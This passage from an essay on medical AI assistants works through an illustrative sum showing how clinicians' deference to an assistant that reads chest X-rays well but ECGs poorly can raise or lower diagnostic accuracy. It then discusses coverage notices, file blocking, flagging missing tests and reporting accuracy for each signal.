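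An assistant may be able to help a novice without reading the ECG. Bihorac describes a study of Chinese medical students in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked the students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, 24.6% of those who had started with the AI that only asked questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The students were tested on only one case, but the result suggests a useful way to respond to an uploaded ECG. The assistant could ask the clinician to compare the ST segments in leads II, III and aVF, and say what a rise in all three would mean.

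### An illustrative sum

For each kind of signal, let d be the share of cases that the clinician gets right alone and a the share that the assistant gets right. Let r be how often the clinician adopts the assistant's answer when the two disagree. The assistant helps when it is right and she is wrong, and does damage when she is right and it is wrong. The share of cases of the helpful kind minus the share of the damaging kind is always a − d. Over n cases, the change in the number of correct answers is therefore

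n × r × (a − d)

This assumes that she gives way equally often to right and wrong answers. If she can tell them apart, the result is better.

The table works through 1,000 cases. Apart from the 69% for practising physicians, all the figures are invented.

| | Chest X-rays | ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, n | 900 | 100 |
| Clinician right alone, d | 80% | 69% |
| Assistant right, a | 85% | 55% |
| Gives way in a disagreement, r | 50% | 50% |
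| Change in correct answers | +22.5 | −7 |

The assistant gives 15.5 more correct answers overall, but this count treats every mistake as equally harmful. A mistake about a heart attack usually matters more than one about a routine X-ray. If each ECG mistake does five times as much harm, the ECG loss rises from 7 to 35, which is more than the gain of 22.5.

With these figures, the total depends on r, how often she defers to the assistant on ECGs. The weighted loss is 100 × r × 0.14 × 5 = 70r, which equals the gain of 22.5 when r is 32%. Above that, the assistant does more harm than good. If the assistant refused every ECG, r would be zero and the clinic would keep the full gain on X-rays. The mammography experiment suggests that 32% is easy to exceed. Wrong suggestions in that experiment led very experienced radiologists to get wrong about 45% of the ratings they would otherwise have got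 right, and inexperienced ones about 75%.

The result can reverse for a different user. A medical student who reads 42% of ECGs correctly would get 6.5 more correct answers per 100 with the same assistant, and would gain more by trusting it more. An assistant that covers only some signals can therefore be safer than no assistant for some users and more dangerous for others.

### Changing the product

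A developer could state the assistant's coverage when the user uploads a file, for example "tested on chest X-rays, not tested on ECGs". The clinician would see this before she had an answer to rely on, and it would lower r in the sum. General disclaimers seem too weak, since Fowler received his grades despite them. A notice about ECGs is more specific, but a busy clinician could still click past it, especially if the assistant has just been right about an X-ray. Highlighting the parts of an image that the model used is no substitute for a notice. In a US study of 457 clinicians that Bihorac describes, biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and this kind of highlighting on X-rays recovered little of the loss.

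Blocking unsupported files is more reliable because the user gets no reading to trust. Software can easily reject a waveform file, and a small image classifier could recognise most photographs of ECGs. The message that appears instead needs as much care as the block. Fixed text that clinicians have written and checked would be safer than a refusal written by the model. In an early study that Gendler and colleagues reviewed, Bing Chat left out key first-aid steps for a heart attack in 25% to 45% of cases. A block also removes any benefit the remote clinic would have had from a reading, so a developer might let such clinics turn the block off after testing the assistant on their own ECGs.

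If nobody uploads the ECG, an upload notice or a block won't help, so the assistant has to name the missing evidence in its answer. Ordinary software could keep a list of the tests each complaint requires, such as an ECG and a troponin test for chest pain, and check it before the model answers. For the patient at the clinic, the assistant would report a HEART score of "3 to 5, ECG missing" and wouldn't call him low risk. A warning underneath a finished score of 3 would probably help less, since Southern and Arnsten's residents changed their treatment even when they weren't misled about the ECG. Listing the data used would also have shown Fowler when ChatGPT had left out his blood tests.

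Reporting accuracy separately for each signal helps the people who buy and approve an assistant. In the illustrative sum, the assistant is right in 82% of all cases and the clinician in 78.9%, so a single average would make the assistant look better than the clinician, although it is 14 points worse on ECGs. Buyers also need published accuracy figures for the inputs an assistant is designed to read. Seugling reports a test of ten consumer skin cancer apps, all designed to read skin photographs. The apps detected between 42.2% and 96.4% of the cancerous and precancerous lesions, and none correctly identified more than 80% of the harmless ones. A hospital would also need to test its own staff on the same ECGs as the assistant, because an assistant that helps its students may mislead its cardiologists.
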